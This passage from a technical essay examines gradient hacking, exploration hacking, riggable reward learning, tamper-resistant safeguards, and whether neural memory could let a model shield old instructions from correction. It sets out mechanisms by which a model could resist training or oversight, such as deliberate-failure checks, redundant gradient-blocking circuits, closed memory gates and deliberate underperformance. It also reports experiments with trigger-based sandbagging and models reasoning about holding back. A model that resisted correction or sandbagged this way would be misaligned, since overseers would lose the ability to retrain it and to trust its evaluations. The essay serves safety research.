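One explanation is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period than the inner loop. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had it maximize the total reward over $T$ steps. The agents cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

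Population-based training caused failures even with $T = 1$, so another mechanism must also have contributed. Suppose five agents are all cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step, and it becomes a candidate for replacement. Its copy does well for one step and then has the same problem. Cooperators keep earning 0, so defection has trouble spreading. Selection favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

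The same correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An occasional random defection earned 0.5 and raised the estimated value of defecting, but several defections in a row earned −0.5 each and lowered it again, so the estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal.

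In a larger set that included those five, 10 of 30 runs failed, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But the failures depended on a setup in which the agent started with one artificial memory of defecting and being punished, and its first move followed a cooperative one. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect.

### News recommendations and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that topic and changed how likely that type of user was to return. The recommender's task was to predict clicks, so it could do better by learning its users' interests or by ending up with users whose clicks were easier to predict.

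Accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, and below that, population-based training caused less shift. Perhaps only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive, in which case a safety test on a weak model could miss it.

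The recommender simulation gives weaker evidence than the unit tests. The simulated users would have changed under any recommender, and one type of user usually dominated within a few hundred steps. The results also held only if the types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates and then moves to another copy, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The outer loop is therefore less likely to favor the learner that cooperated.

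Context swapping reduced unit-test failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it prevented majority cooperation in every Q-learning run. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it made learning harder without population-based training. The researchers think this is because the copies had diverged, so the best recommendations for one user base were wrong for another.

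These tests appear to have no published replication. Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that continual learning makes auto-induced shift worse, and that a model which keeps learning could adapt to repeated safety evaluations. Her slides contain no new experiment on either point.

### Learners that influence what they are supposed to want

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presents a related theory about agents that can influence how they learn their own goals. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

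Suppose a child takes its career goal from whichever parent it asks. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change the goal it can expect to end up with. They compare it to what Everitt and Hutter call a feedback tampering incentive. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the right goal is then a fact about the world and asking either parent only reveals it.

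In a middle case, an agent can't change the expected goal but can still manipulate the process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can change its goal to having the opposing side win. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still prefers to make the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

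A memory that stores a user's wishes could have the same weakness. An assistant that asks "Shall I skip the slow checks?" may get a different answer than if it had asked "How careful should I be?", and it will then remember that answer as the user's preference. Training on fixed transcripts can't reward the assistant for choosing the more convenient question, but reinforcement learning can if the final rating depends on whether the assistant did what the user agreed to.

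The theory describes agents that know how their actions affect the learning process and plan to maximize the reward they will end up with. With a neural memory, the reward still comes from the trainer's grader and is separate from the stored preference. If the grader checks for careful work regardless of what the user said, the model gets no reward for persuading the user to accept careless work.

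### From changing an environment to changing a memory

The learners that Krueger and colleagues studied changed the world outside them, and ordinary gradient descent ignored that effect because no gradient passed through it. A neural memory is part of the network, so gradients do pass through it. Training therefore doesn't need a population of models or an unusual outer loop to reward a write for its later effects. In their terms, the incentives look like this:

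| Training | To influence later computation | To influence later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, gradients through the whole sequence | Revealed | Absent |
| Fixed text, memory carried past the point where gradients stop | Revealed within a window, mostly hidden beyond it | Absent |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs | Revealed | Revealed, as far as training counts later rewards |

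The closest match to their experiment is a memory that carries over from one training window to the next when gradients do not. Gradient descent then treats the inherited memory as part of the environment. An early write may help or harm performance in a later window, but the gradient doesn't include that effect. If developers train several versions and keep the one that does best over the whole task, this selection could favor writes that improve performance in later windows, much as population-based training favored cooperation in the experiment.

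This selection would usually be far weaker than in the experiments. Population-based training repeatedly copied all the parameters of successful learners, whereas choosing one of 16 finished models provides at most four bits of information. A small version of the first unit test could show whether this weaker selection matters. It would use a memory write that makes predictions worse in one window and better in the next, and compare ordinary training with training that also selects among whole models.

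Context swapping would be hard to apply to neural memory. Exchanging memories between learners at every boundary would stop each learner from benefiting from its own writes, but it would also give an assistant in one conversation the memories from another conversation. The intended solution in the unit tests didn't require doing anything for later benefit. A neural memory is meant to store information that helps later, so removing the incentive to do that altogether would defeat its purpose.

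Whether training rewards entrenchment depends on the episodes and the grader. A write that keeps the model following an old goal after the user has changed it will lower the reward if the training episodes include such changes and the grader detects them. If every episode keeps the same goal throughout, resisting a new goal does not lower the reward, and a write that protects the first instruction from distracting text may raise it. Developers can therefore influence how correctable a memory is by choosing how often the goal changes during training episodes.

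## The gradient-hacking argument and the case against it

In the cases so far, training shaped the model's memory writes. According to the gradient-hacking argument, a model might also shape its own training. If it has a goal of its own, it might compute in ways that cause training to preserve that goal or even advance it. The argument concerns ordinary weights, not neural memory, but it is the best-known account of how a network could influence its own updates. Most objections to it depend on exactly how those updates work.

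### A check that fails on purpose

The idea of gradient hacking comes from a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about models that learn during training to pursue an objective of their own. Such a model might realize that it is in training and behave well only so that gradient descent doesn't change its objective. Hubinger (2019), who co-wrote the paper, expanded the footnote into a longer argument in *Gradient hacking*.

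Suppose a model aims to collect as much computing power as it can, and training would gradually weaken this aim. On every input, the model could check whether it still has the aim, and give terrible answers if it doesn't. Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed. Changing the aim while the check stays in place would make the loss much worse, so on Hubinger's account gradient descent doesn't change the aim. If the model started failing, training would probably remove the check, so the strategy depends on the model never reaching that point.

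Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Gradient descent moves downhill by following the local slope. Hubinger's check would put a ridge next to the model's current position, and he argues that this is enough, because a nearby ridge can divert gradient descent even if the distant valleys don't change. The model wouldn't need to edit its own weights to create the ridge, because its computation already determines the height at each point.

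Hubinger worries about a scenario in which inspection tools can detect deceptive reasoning but cost so much that developers run them only once, after training. A deceptive model might steer training so that the harmful behavior becomes a fixed habit and the reasoning behind it disappears before the inspection. He thinks this would be easier for a model that can read and write state, such as a recurrent network or a Transformer that attends to its own earlier output. The model could write down a commitment to a policy and follow any commitment it finds, without thinking again about why it made it. He proposes running the tools throughout training.

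### Gradient, exploration and credit hacking

Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, defines gradient hacking by two conditions. The model must know something about where training could lead that the training algorithm doesn't use when choosing updates. It must also use that knowledge to influence its training over the medium term, even if the effect eventually disappears. A temporary effect could still matter if it lasts until developers deploy the model.

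One of Ngo's examples comes from reinforcement learning. A model can predict that certain actions would earn a high reward but never takes them, so training never reinforces them. Another example involves a saddle point, where the loss landscape slopes down on two opposite sides and a small push decides which way training goes. A model that detected it was at such a point might choose an output that pushes training toward one side. Ngo also suggests that a recurrent model could produce a thought earlier or later in a sequence to change how strongly training reinforces it, since gradients can fade over time. He calls his intuitions about this case "particularly fuzzy".

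Ngo now uses "gradient hacking" only for cases that exploit gradient descent itself, and "exploration hacking" for a model that exploits reinforcement learning by choosing which actions to try. "Credit hacking" covers both, along with cases in which several models coordinate over which of them gets rewarded.

He has doubts about the whole category. A model might know that taking over a datacenter would earn a high reward, but never do it because it has learned to obey people. That fits his original definition, but it looks like a model just acting on a goal it has learned. He expects much stronger effects where the usual assumptions of training fail even slightly, for example if a model can leave itself persistent notes or generates data it later trains on.

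### Why a threat doesn't stop gradient descent

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that the check needs a threshold, and Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) develops the same objection. Let $g$ measure how far training has moved the model's goal, starting from 0, and suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit of $g$. The model fails completely if $g$ passes 1. At $g = 0.99$ the slope is the same as at 0, so the planned failure has no effect on the gradient. Steps of 0.3 take $g$ to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, where the model fails. Ngo expects training to bounce back and forth across the threshold until something else changes, most likely the model's commitment to failing or its ability to notice that its goal has moved.

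*Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a derivative. On a smooth loss landscape, if a tiny increase in a weight raises the loss, a tiny decrease must lower it by about the same amount, so the model can't make both changes raise the loss to first order. It can keep a weight fixed only if the gradient is zero at the weight's current value, and a penalty that begins some distance from that value doesn't make it zero.

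A penalty that grows gradually does better. Suppose the loss is

$$L = -g + \tfrac{c}{2}\, g^2$$

where $c$ is the strength of the check. Gradient descent settles where the benefit of moving the goal balances the penalty, at $g = 1/c$, so a check of strength 10 holds $g$ at 0.1. Ngo describes this kind of balance, in which the model keeps failing in small ways. But $c$ is also a product of the weights. Its gradient is $g^2/2$, which is positive whenever the goal has moved at all, so training weakens the check.

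This can take a long time. If $c$ is a single weight and the step size is 0.01, the check takes about 58,000 steps to lose half its strength, and $g$ has only reached 0.2 by then. Without the check, $g$ would go from 0.1 to 0.2 in ten steps. The check then collapses within roughly another 8,000 steps. A real check would depend on many weights, and training could weaken it through any of them, so it would probably collapse sooner. Still, the example shows that a check can affect training for a long time before gradient descent removes it.

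Hubinger replies, in a passage Ngo quotes, that a deceptive model would already have almost perfect loss. Changing the goal would then not improve the loss, and the check would only have to resist random drift. In the example, the $-g$ term disappears, $g$ stays near 0 and there is hardly any pressure on $c$. Ngo doubts that this case is relevant, because the real world is too complex for a model to score perfectly and developers can always set harder tasks.

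Another commenter proposed protecting the check by building it twice. Suppose two subnetworks can each ruin the answer. If $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each one fires, from 0 to 1, the total failure could be $a + b - ab$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which is zero when the other subnetwork fires fully. If both fire fully, neither gets a gradient, because removing one alone would change nothing. Critics answered that training can still change anything the two share, such as an activation they both take as input. They also asked how the second copy would arise, since it would be useless until both were complete.

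Ngo thinks a more durable version is possible. If a model decides to interfere with training by using general reasoning that it needs for everything else, training can't easily remove the decision without making the model worse at its job. An agent could also leave itself messages that persist from one training episode to the next. Even if gradient descent returned its weights to what they were before it began interfering, reading a message could make it start again. Ngo thinks gradient hacking would be much harder to start if the environment and the agent's memory were completely reset after every episode.

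Hubinger himself had given up the original example by November 2022, according to a footnote in *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*.

### Attempts to build an example

A commenter on Hubinger's post describes training a network to recognize handwritten digits but always mistake one digit for another, something like reading every 3 as an 8. The training also pushed the gradients on those two digits to zero, in the hope that later fine-tuning couldn't correct the mistake. Fine-tuning on correct labels corrected it anyway. The commenter was recalling the experiment a year and a half later and hadn't tried very hard to make it work.

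A zero gradient is a weak defense because it holds only at one exact setting of the weights. The other eight digits still produce gradients, and once these move the weights slightly, the gradients on 3s and 8s may no longer be zero.

Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to design an example of gradient hacking by hand. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* (2021) reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A commenter on the post points out that even a successful design would have demonstrated only the techniques, since real gradient hacking requires a model that can represent its own training process. That requirement makes the failures more informative, because the designers already knew exactly how gradient descent works and could set every weight, yet they still couldn't build a good example.

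Hand-built shields may still be possible. A later comment on Hubinger's post mentions a paper with a construction, similar to the doubled check, that apparently does block gradients. This doesn't show that a network could build one for itself.

### Five properties of gradient descent

The most detailed case against gradient hacking is Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from an AI safety company. Its author had also tried and failed to build small examples, and allows that this might show only a lack of imagination. The essay covers supervised training on independent examples from a fixed source, and argues that five properties of ideal gradient descent leave almost no room for a hacker:

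| Property | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It updates everything at once | Every weight that affects the loss gets its own update, including the weights that implement the hacking |
| It takes the steepest direction | A harmful part can't survive just because the network as a whole is still improving |
| It keeps no state | Raising the loss now earns no credit for lowering it later |
| It is first-order | Threats that depend on how several weights interact have no influence |
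| It is infinitesimal | A cliff a short distance away doesn't affect the gradient |

Much of the argument depends on the first property. Suppose one part of a network makes another part give wrong answers. In a single step, gradient descent changes the interfering part, the inputs it relies on, the connections through which it interferes, the part it interferes with, and the later layers that pass the error on. A gradient hacker would have to protect all of these.

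The essay argues that genetic algorithms are easier to exploit because they accept any change that improves the whole network. A harmful part can survive if it is bundled with useful ones. Population-based training, which led Krueger and colleagues' learners to cooperate, also selects whole learners.

Not all of these properties count against the hacker, though. The doubled check works, to the extent that it does, because gradient descent is first-order and the gradient measures only the effect of changing one weight at a time. Removing both subnetworks would help, but removing either one alone would not. Gradient descent is also stateless only in its ideal form. Developers usually train large models with optimizers that keep running averages of past gradients, so an earlier gradient can still influence a later step.

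Conjecture's essay grants several exceptions of its own:

- Developers often clip gradients, which means capping their size to keep training stable. If the cap limits a weight to moving 0.01 per step, halving a weight of 1,000 takes 50,000 steps, so a hacker might protect itself with very large weights.
- Training averages gradients over a batch of examples. A part that raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others might make its own gradients cancel.
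- Where the landscape is nearly flat or very unevenly curved, gradient descent makes slow progress, and a hacker could last for an entire training run.
- Some networks contain stop-gradients, points where the designers block gradients on purpose, or operations with no useful derivative. Anything behind them is out of reach.

The essay describes most of these as manageable, because developers can see them without understanding what the network is doing. They know where they put the stop-gradients and can log which updates get clipped. Cancellation across a batch would be much harder to spot.

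There is also a wider exception when a model's outputs affect which data it trains on next, as in reinforcement learning. The model could then produce outputs that lead to training data favorable to the hacker. None of the five properties prevents this, because gradient descent updates the model on whatever data it receives.

### Training weights to resist later training

Separate research shows that people can train weights to resist gradient descent, at least for a while. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, often in a few steps, so researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2022. They used an outer loop to train the weights of BERT-style language models so that later training on a harmful task would go badly.

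Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took this approach to a modern language model. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step, it simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how safe the result is, and adjusts the weights from which the attack started. If $w$ stands for the weights, TAR minimizes

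$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\text{attack}(w))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{keep}}(w)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low if the model is still safe after the attack, $L_{\text{keep}}$ preserves its ordinary abilities, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. To save computation, the method doesn't differentiate through the attack. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

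The choice of $L_{\text{safe}}$ mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model learned to make the loss spike for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. A loss that rewarded the attacked model for uncertain next-token predictions worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

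They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. The simulated attacks in training lasted 64 steps, and most of the real ones lasted 500. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method, averaging over up to 26 attacks:

| Accuracy on restricted topics | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
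|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by about 10.6 percentage points on average. A version designed to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests did less well. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR was also weaker against some attacks unlike those in its training, such as those that used unusual learning rates or trained only a small set of added weights.

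These results count against any claim that gradient descent must quickly undo whatever it is trained to undo. But the resistance came from an outer loop that people designed to train the model against simulated attacks, not from the model protecting itself. A neural memory also has an outer loop, which trains the network to account for later updates, so it could in principle acquire resistance in the same way, without the model planning anything.

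### How well the resistance lasted

TAR has not held up well in later work. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning can consistently undo it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) weakened it without fine-tuning. In one attack, they found the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and removed it from the weights. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the success rate against TAR from 5% to 26%, counting a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked.

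Kuo and colleagues also tested SEAM, which comes closer to Hubinger's model that fails on purpose. SEAM trains a model so that the gradient for harmful text points opposite to the gradient for ordinary text. As a result, a training step that improves the model on harmful text makes it worse at everything else. The same edit raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73%.

Even if SEAM worked perfectly, it wouldn't create the ridge that Hubinger described. The attacker's loss still falls during fine-tuning, so gradient descent continues, and the damage appears only on text that the attacker isn't training on. SEAM may still deter attackers, who may give up when they see that the model is ruined.

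It is hard to say which defense is best because papers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, and tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses this record to argue against gradient hacking. Developers who want a model to resist fine-tuning can choose the data, the optimizer and the outer loop, while a model trying to protect itself can act only through its activations and outputs. If developers can't find weights that resist for long, a model of roughly human ability should find it even harder.

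The argument is sensible, but it depends on how good the developers' methods are, and the post concedes that current methods may be poor. The argument also covers only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people supply the correct answers. A commenter adds that models with hidden triggers may be a counterexample, because training may fail to remove a behavior that appears only when triggered.

### Exploration hacking works better

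The evidence looks different when the model generates its own training data. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning and then tried to overcome the resistance. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the attempts that do better than expected, so a model that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from the reward.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task mentioned a software package used for safety tests. The model passed about 65% of tests without this trigger and 20% with it. If the researchers had trained the habit for only 40 steps, reinforcement learning recovered much of the hidden ability. If they had trained it for 180 steps, reinforcement learning did not improve performance with the trigger, though the model still did well on tasks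 without it.

How a model underperformed could matter more than how reliably it did so. On a test with four choices per question, a model trained to pick any wrong answer did so 95% of the time, yet reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to over 50%, more than twice the score from guessing. A model that always tried to pick the shortest answer did so only 80% of the time, but its accuracy didn't improve at all. Perhaps a model following a fixed rule varies its answers too little for reinforcement learning to change its behavior.

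Supervised fine-tuning quickly reversed the resistance. Ten steps were enough in one task, and about 100 in the coding task, even for the strongly trained model. This is what one would expect from Conjecture's essay, since a model can withhold its own good attempts but not correct answers that someone else supplies. Other language models could also detect the deliberate failures from the code and its accompanying short justifications.

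Jang and colleagues built this behavior into their models, so the experiments show that it can work but don't show whether models adopt it unprompted. When the researchers gave leading models information about the models' own training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. The models did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the prompt stated it. The researchers conclude that the models were limited mainly by how inclined they were to act on such plans, rather than by their ability to think of them.

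### The position in 2026

Gradient hacking in the narrow sense remains hypothetical. The March 2026 post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* finds no evidence that a model has ever shaped its weights to resist supervised fine-tuning. If fine-tuning did fail to bring out an ability, researchers would first need to rule out more ordinary explanations. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) treats these as a greater concern. For example, fine-tuning may need too many examples, or human demonstrations may not suit the way a model best solves a task.

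Hubinger has come to agree with much of the critics' view. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he calls gradient hacking "quite difficult", because a model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its own thinking would affect its performance, and then rearrange its thinking accordingly. He expects developers to be able to trust tests based on supervised fine-tuning until models are well beyond human ability. But he thinks gradient hacking might be quite easy for systems that can record their commitments in a database or directly modify their own weights.

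## Whether those obstacles hold for a model's own memory updates

Hubinger's exception for systems that directly modify their own weights seems to cover neural memory. The properties of gradient descent that make gradient hacking hard give little protection in the inner loop, which changes the memory, but they mostly hold in the outer loop, which trains the controller.

### The five properties in the inner loop

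Conjecture argues in its essay that a gradient hacker can't shield itself, because gradient descent updates every weight that affects the loss. In Titans, the inner loop updates only the memory. Behrouz and colleagues describe the matrices that produce keys and values as hyperparameters of the inner loss, meaning settings that the inner loop doesn't change. If the controller encodes a user's correction badly, the inner loop changes the memory but not the encoding. Conjecture concedes that gradient hackers are easy to construct if gradient descent can't reach their circuitry or connections, and the inner loop can't reach the controller while the model runs.

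The next-token design updates whole feed-forward layers. But Tandon and colleagues freeze the attention, normalization and embedding layers, because updating them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. The earlier blocks, which shape everything the later ones receive, also aren't updated during use.

Each inner step in the simplest Titans rule follows steepest descent, but on a loss that the controller helps define. Jang and colleagues describe gradient hacking as manipulating the loss landscape directly. A Titans controller shapes the inner loss landscape simply by supplying the target values. If it encodes "run the tests" as "skip the tests", steepest descent moves the memory efficiently towards the wrong value.

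Momentum makes the inner loop stateful, so an earlier write can change the effect of a later one. Suppose the memory is a single number that currently returns 1, the correct value is 0, and the write strength θ is 0.25. Without momentum, one correction lowers the memory to 0.5. If an earlier write has left momentum of 0.5 in the opposite direction and η is 0.9, then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 carries over. This cancels nine-tenths of the correction, and the memory falls only to 0.95. Even so, the inner loop gives a write no credit for reducing a later loss, so a controller can't use it to trade a loss now for a gain later.

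The inner loop is still first-order, so, as in ordinary training, a threat that depends on several memory weights changing together doesn't affect the gradient. This offers little protection, because the controller can stop memory updates directly by setting the write strength to zero.

Inner steps are also finite, and their size depends on the input. Ideal gradient descent would change the memory continuously, whereas a real write jumps from the old value to the new one. The controller helps set the direction and length of that jump.

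Conjecture's argument also assumes that the model can't influence its training data. In the next-token design, this assumption fails once the model learns from text it has generated.

### The same properties in the outer loop

The outer loop restores the first property, because ordinary training updates the weights that produce the keys, values and gates. If the controller's choice of gate raises a later loss, the gradient reaches the weights that produced that choice. The outer loop also follows the direction of steepest descent on the real training loss instead of the memory's own loss.

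The outer loop runs each memory update in full and measures the loss afterwards, so the training loss reflects the damage if a finite inner step goes over a cliff. But the outer gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes to the controller, so it might miss a cliff that a slightly larger change would reach.

The outer loop uses gradients of gradients to account for how one write alters the next, but it is still a first-order method because it measures the effect of changing each slow weight separately. Two redundant shields, like the doubled check, could therefore still block its gradient.

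The outer loop keeps no state between training examples, but it does keep state within each one. It allows a write that makes the current prediction worse if later predictions improve enough, a trade-off that Conjecture's essay rules out for ordinary gradient descent. A useful memory depends on such trade-offs, and so would any learned tendency to protect an old memory for later use.

Some designs cut this credit on purpose. *TNT* trains Titans with small local memories that reset to a learned starting state at the beginning of each segment, so that the segments can be processed in parallel. A larger global memory carries information between segments. The reset removes the local write along with its gradient, so the write cannot directly affect the next segment. This is safer than cutting the gradient but keeping the memory, which would let the write affect the next segment without training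 accounting for it.

The outer loop also fits the controller to a particular way of updating the memory. In *TNT*, a 550-million-parameter Titans model trained with 64-token chunks predicted text best when it also ran with 64-token chunks. Smaller chunks made its predictions worse, even though they give more up-to-date gradients. Developers who change the update schedule after training can't assume that the controller will still update the memory well.

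### A memory that the controller protects

Suppose a coding assistant's memory returns $m = 0$ for the testing key, which leads the assistant to skip tests. The user then asks it to run them. The controller encodes the request as $v = 1$ under the same key but sets the write strength θ for that key to zero. Assume the key has length 1 and there is no momentum or forgetting.

In the inner loop, this protection is complete. The surprise is large, but the write multiplies it by zero, so $m$ does not change even if the user repeats the request a hundred times.

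Now suppose the outer loop trains on conversations like this one, and a later prediction requires the memory to return $v$. After a write of strength θ, the memory returns $m - 2\theta(m - v)$, so the later loss is

$$L(\theta) = (1 - 2\theta)^2 (m - v)^2$$

Its derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = -4(1 - 2\theta)(m - v)^2$$

which equals $-4(m - v)^2$ at θ = 0. This is negative whenever the old and new values differ, so gradient descent raises θ and opens the gate. If the training program adjusts θ directly with a step size of 0.05, the first few steps are:

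| Outer-loop steps | θ | Value returned after one correction | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.784 | 0.047 |

Hubinger's check was meant to turn gradient descent back by raising the loss in its path. But opening a closed gate lowers the loss, so gradient descent pushes the gate to open. The gradient also grows with the square of the disagreement, so a gate that blocks a large correction is pushed harder than one that blocks a small one.

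The controller could also misrepresent the correction. Let $y$ be the value that the later prediction really needs. The loss is then

$$L = \big(m + 2\theta(v - m) - y\big)^2$$

If $v$ equals $m$, opening the gate changes nothing, so the gate gets no gradient. If θ is zero, changing $v$ changes nothing, so the value gets no gradient. When both conditions hold, each removes the gradient that would change the other, as in the doubled check.

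This balance is fragile. Suppose $y - m = 1$, and both θ and $v - m$ start at 0.001. With a step size of 0.01, each grows by about 4% per step, so both pass 0.1 in about 120 steps. The shield lasts longer if $v$ starts on the wrong side of $m$. Opening the gate would then make the prediction worse, so training pushes the gate shut, and the nearly closed gate passes hardly any gradient to correct $v$. But the same slow matrix produces values for all the other text the model reads, so gradients from that text would probably disturb this arrangement.

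### When training leaves the gate closed

The derivative directly trains this gate to open only if some training conversation contains a reversed instruction about tests. Without such a conversation, the gate might still open because the controller has learned to accept other corrections that it represents in a similar way.

A gap in training can cause recurrent models to give early text too much influence. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) compared models' predictions with and without the beginning of a long text. Very distant text should usually matter little, but on texts four times as long as their training sequences, some models depended heavily on the first tokens. The researchers suggest that the models had overfitted to the memory states that occur early in a text and performed badly in states they had never reached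 in training.

The researchers fixed this by training the models further, starting each sequence with the final memory state from a different, unrelated sequence. After 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token sequences kept predicting well at up to 128,000 tokens and no longer depended so heavily on the opening. This supports the idea that the outer loop can quickly correct how a model handles old memories once training includes them. However, the problem it corrected here was poor text prediction, and nobody tested whether the same training would remove a goal.

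Keeping an old memory might also not hurt a model's performance in training. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Mamba-2, a recurrent model that can fade its memory but, unlike models that use the delta rule, doesn't subtract the old value before writing a new one. In one layer, three of the eight memory heads they plotted still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. The memory was so large relative to the length of the training sequences that the model could do well without learning to forget.

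On longer texts, the accumulated contributions interfered with one another. Most of the models could retrieve a five-digit passkey almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens but did poorly beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was recent. Chen and colleagues then trained models with different memory sizes and sequence lengths. A model learned to forget only if its training sequences exceeded a length proportional to the memory's size. As training continued, a small model trained on 512-token sequences improved at recall within 512 tokens but lost some of its early ability to forget.

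Attention can also keep the loss low when the memory is out of date. If the assistant can attend directly to the user's correction, it may run the tests even though its memory still holds the old instruction, so training puts little pressure on the gate to open. The outdated memory would raise the loss only when the correction falls outside the attention window. In Tandon and colleagues' main design, the attention window was as long as most of the training sequences. The memory still improved predictions, so attention didn't remove all pressure on the write rule, but it may have removed much of the pressure to overwrite old instructions.

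In other cases, resisting a new value is the right response. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of attempts to change a memory are real corrections and the rest are misleading text, such as instructions on a web page. If the controller can't tell them apart, the average loss is

$$p(1 - 2\theta)^2(m - v)^2 + (1 - p)(2\theta)^2(m - v)^2$$

which is lowest at θ = $p/2$. If one attempt in ten is a real correction, the best write strength is 0.05, and each correction moves the memory only a tenth of the way. A controller that can distinguish the user from a web page could open the gate for one and close it for the other. Without that ability, training makes the memory resist both.

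Finally, a gate can become too saturated to learn. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* that when a gate's value $f$ comes from a sigmoid, its gradient contains the factor $f(1 - f)$. This factor is almost zero when the gate is close to 0 or 1, and learning "effectively stops". Carrying information for a long time requires gates near those extremes, so the gates that best preserve a memory are also the hardest to retrain.

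In the testing example, suppose θ is the sigmoid of a number $z$, and training adjusts $z$ with a step size of 0.05. Starting from $z = -5$, where θ is about 0.007, θ takes about 760 steps to reach 0.1. Starting from $z = -10$, where θ is about 0.00005, it takes about 110,000 steps.

These figures are for plain gradient descent. Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight that always gets tiny gradients can still change at a normal rate. That wouldn't help much if the same weight also got large gradients from other text. Gu and colleagues propose a second gate that adjusts the first. The combined gate can reach 0.99 while the original is still at 0.9, where it can learn more easily.

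### The case that this is ordinary computation

None of this requires a memory that learns by gradient descent. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM also have gates that can hold a value and block new input, so a skeptic could reasonably say that "gradient hacking" is the wrong name for a network computing its next state from its previous one.

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers studied two designs, LaCT and ViTTT, whose inner loops supposedly memorize key-value pairs. If the designs worked that way, fitting the pairs better should improve performance. But when the researchers ran more inner steps on a trained model, the inner loss fell and performance got worse.

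They also retrained the models from scratch with the inner gradient reversed, so that each update made the memory's own loss higher. In another test, they read the memory with keys in place of queries:

| Version | LaCT perplexity on text (lower is better) | ViTTT image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| Reversed inner gradient | 16.19 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 79.18% |

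Neither change did any real harm. The explanation is algebraic. For a matrix memory without forgetting, the output for a query $q$ is

$$M_0 q + \sum_i u_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

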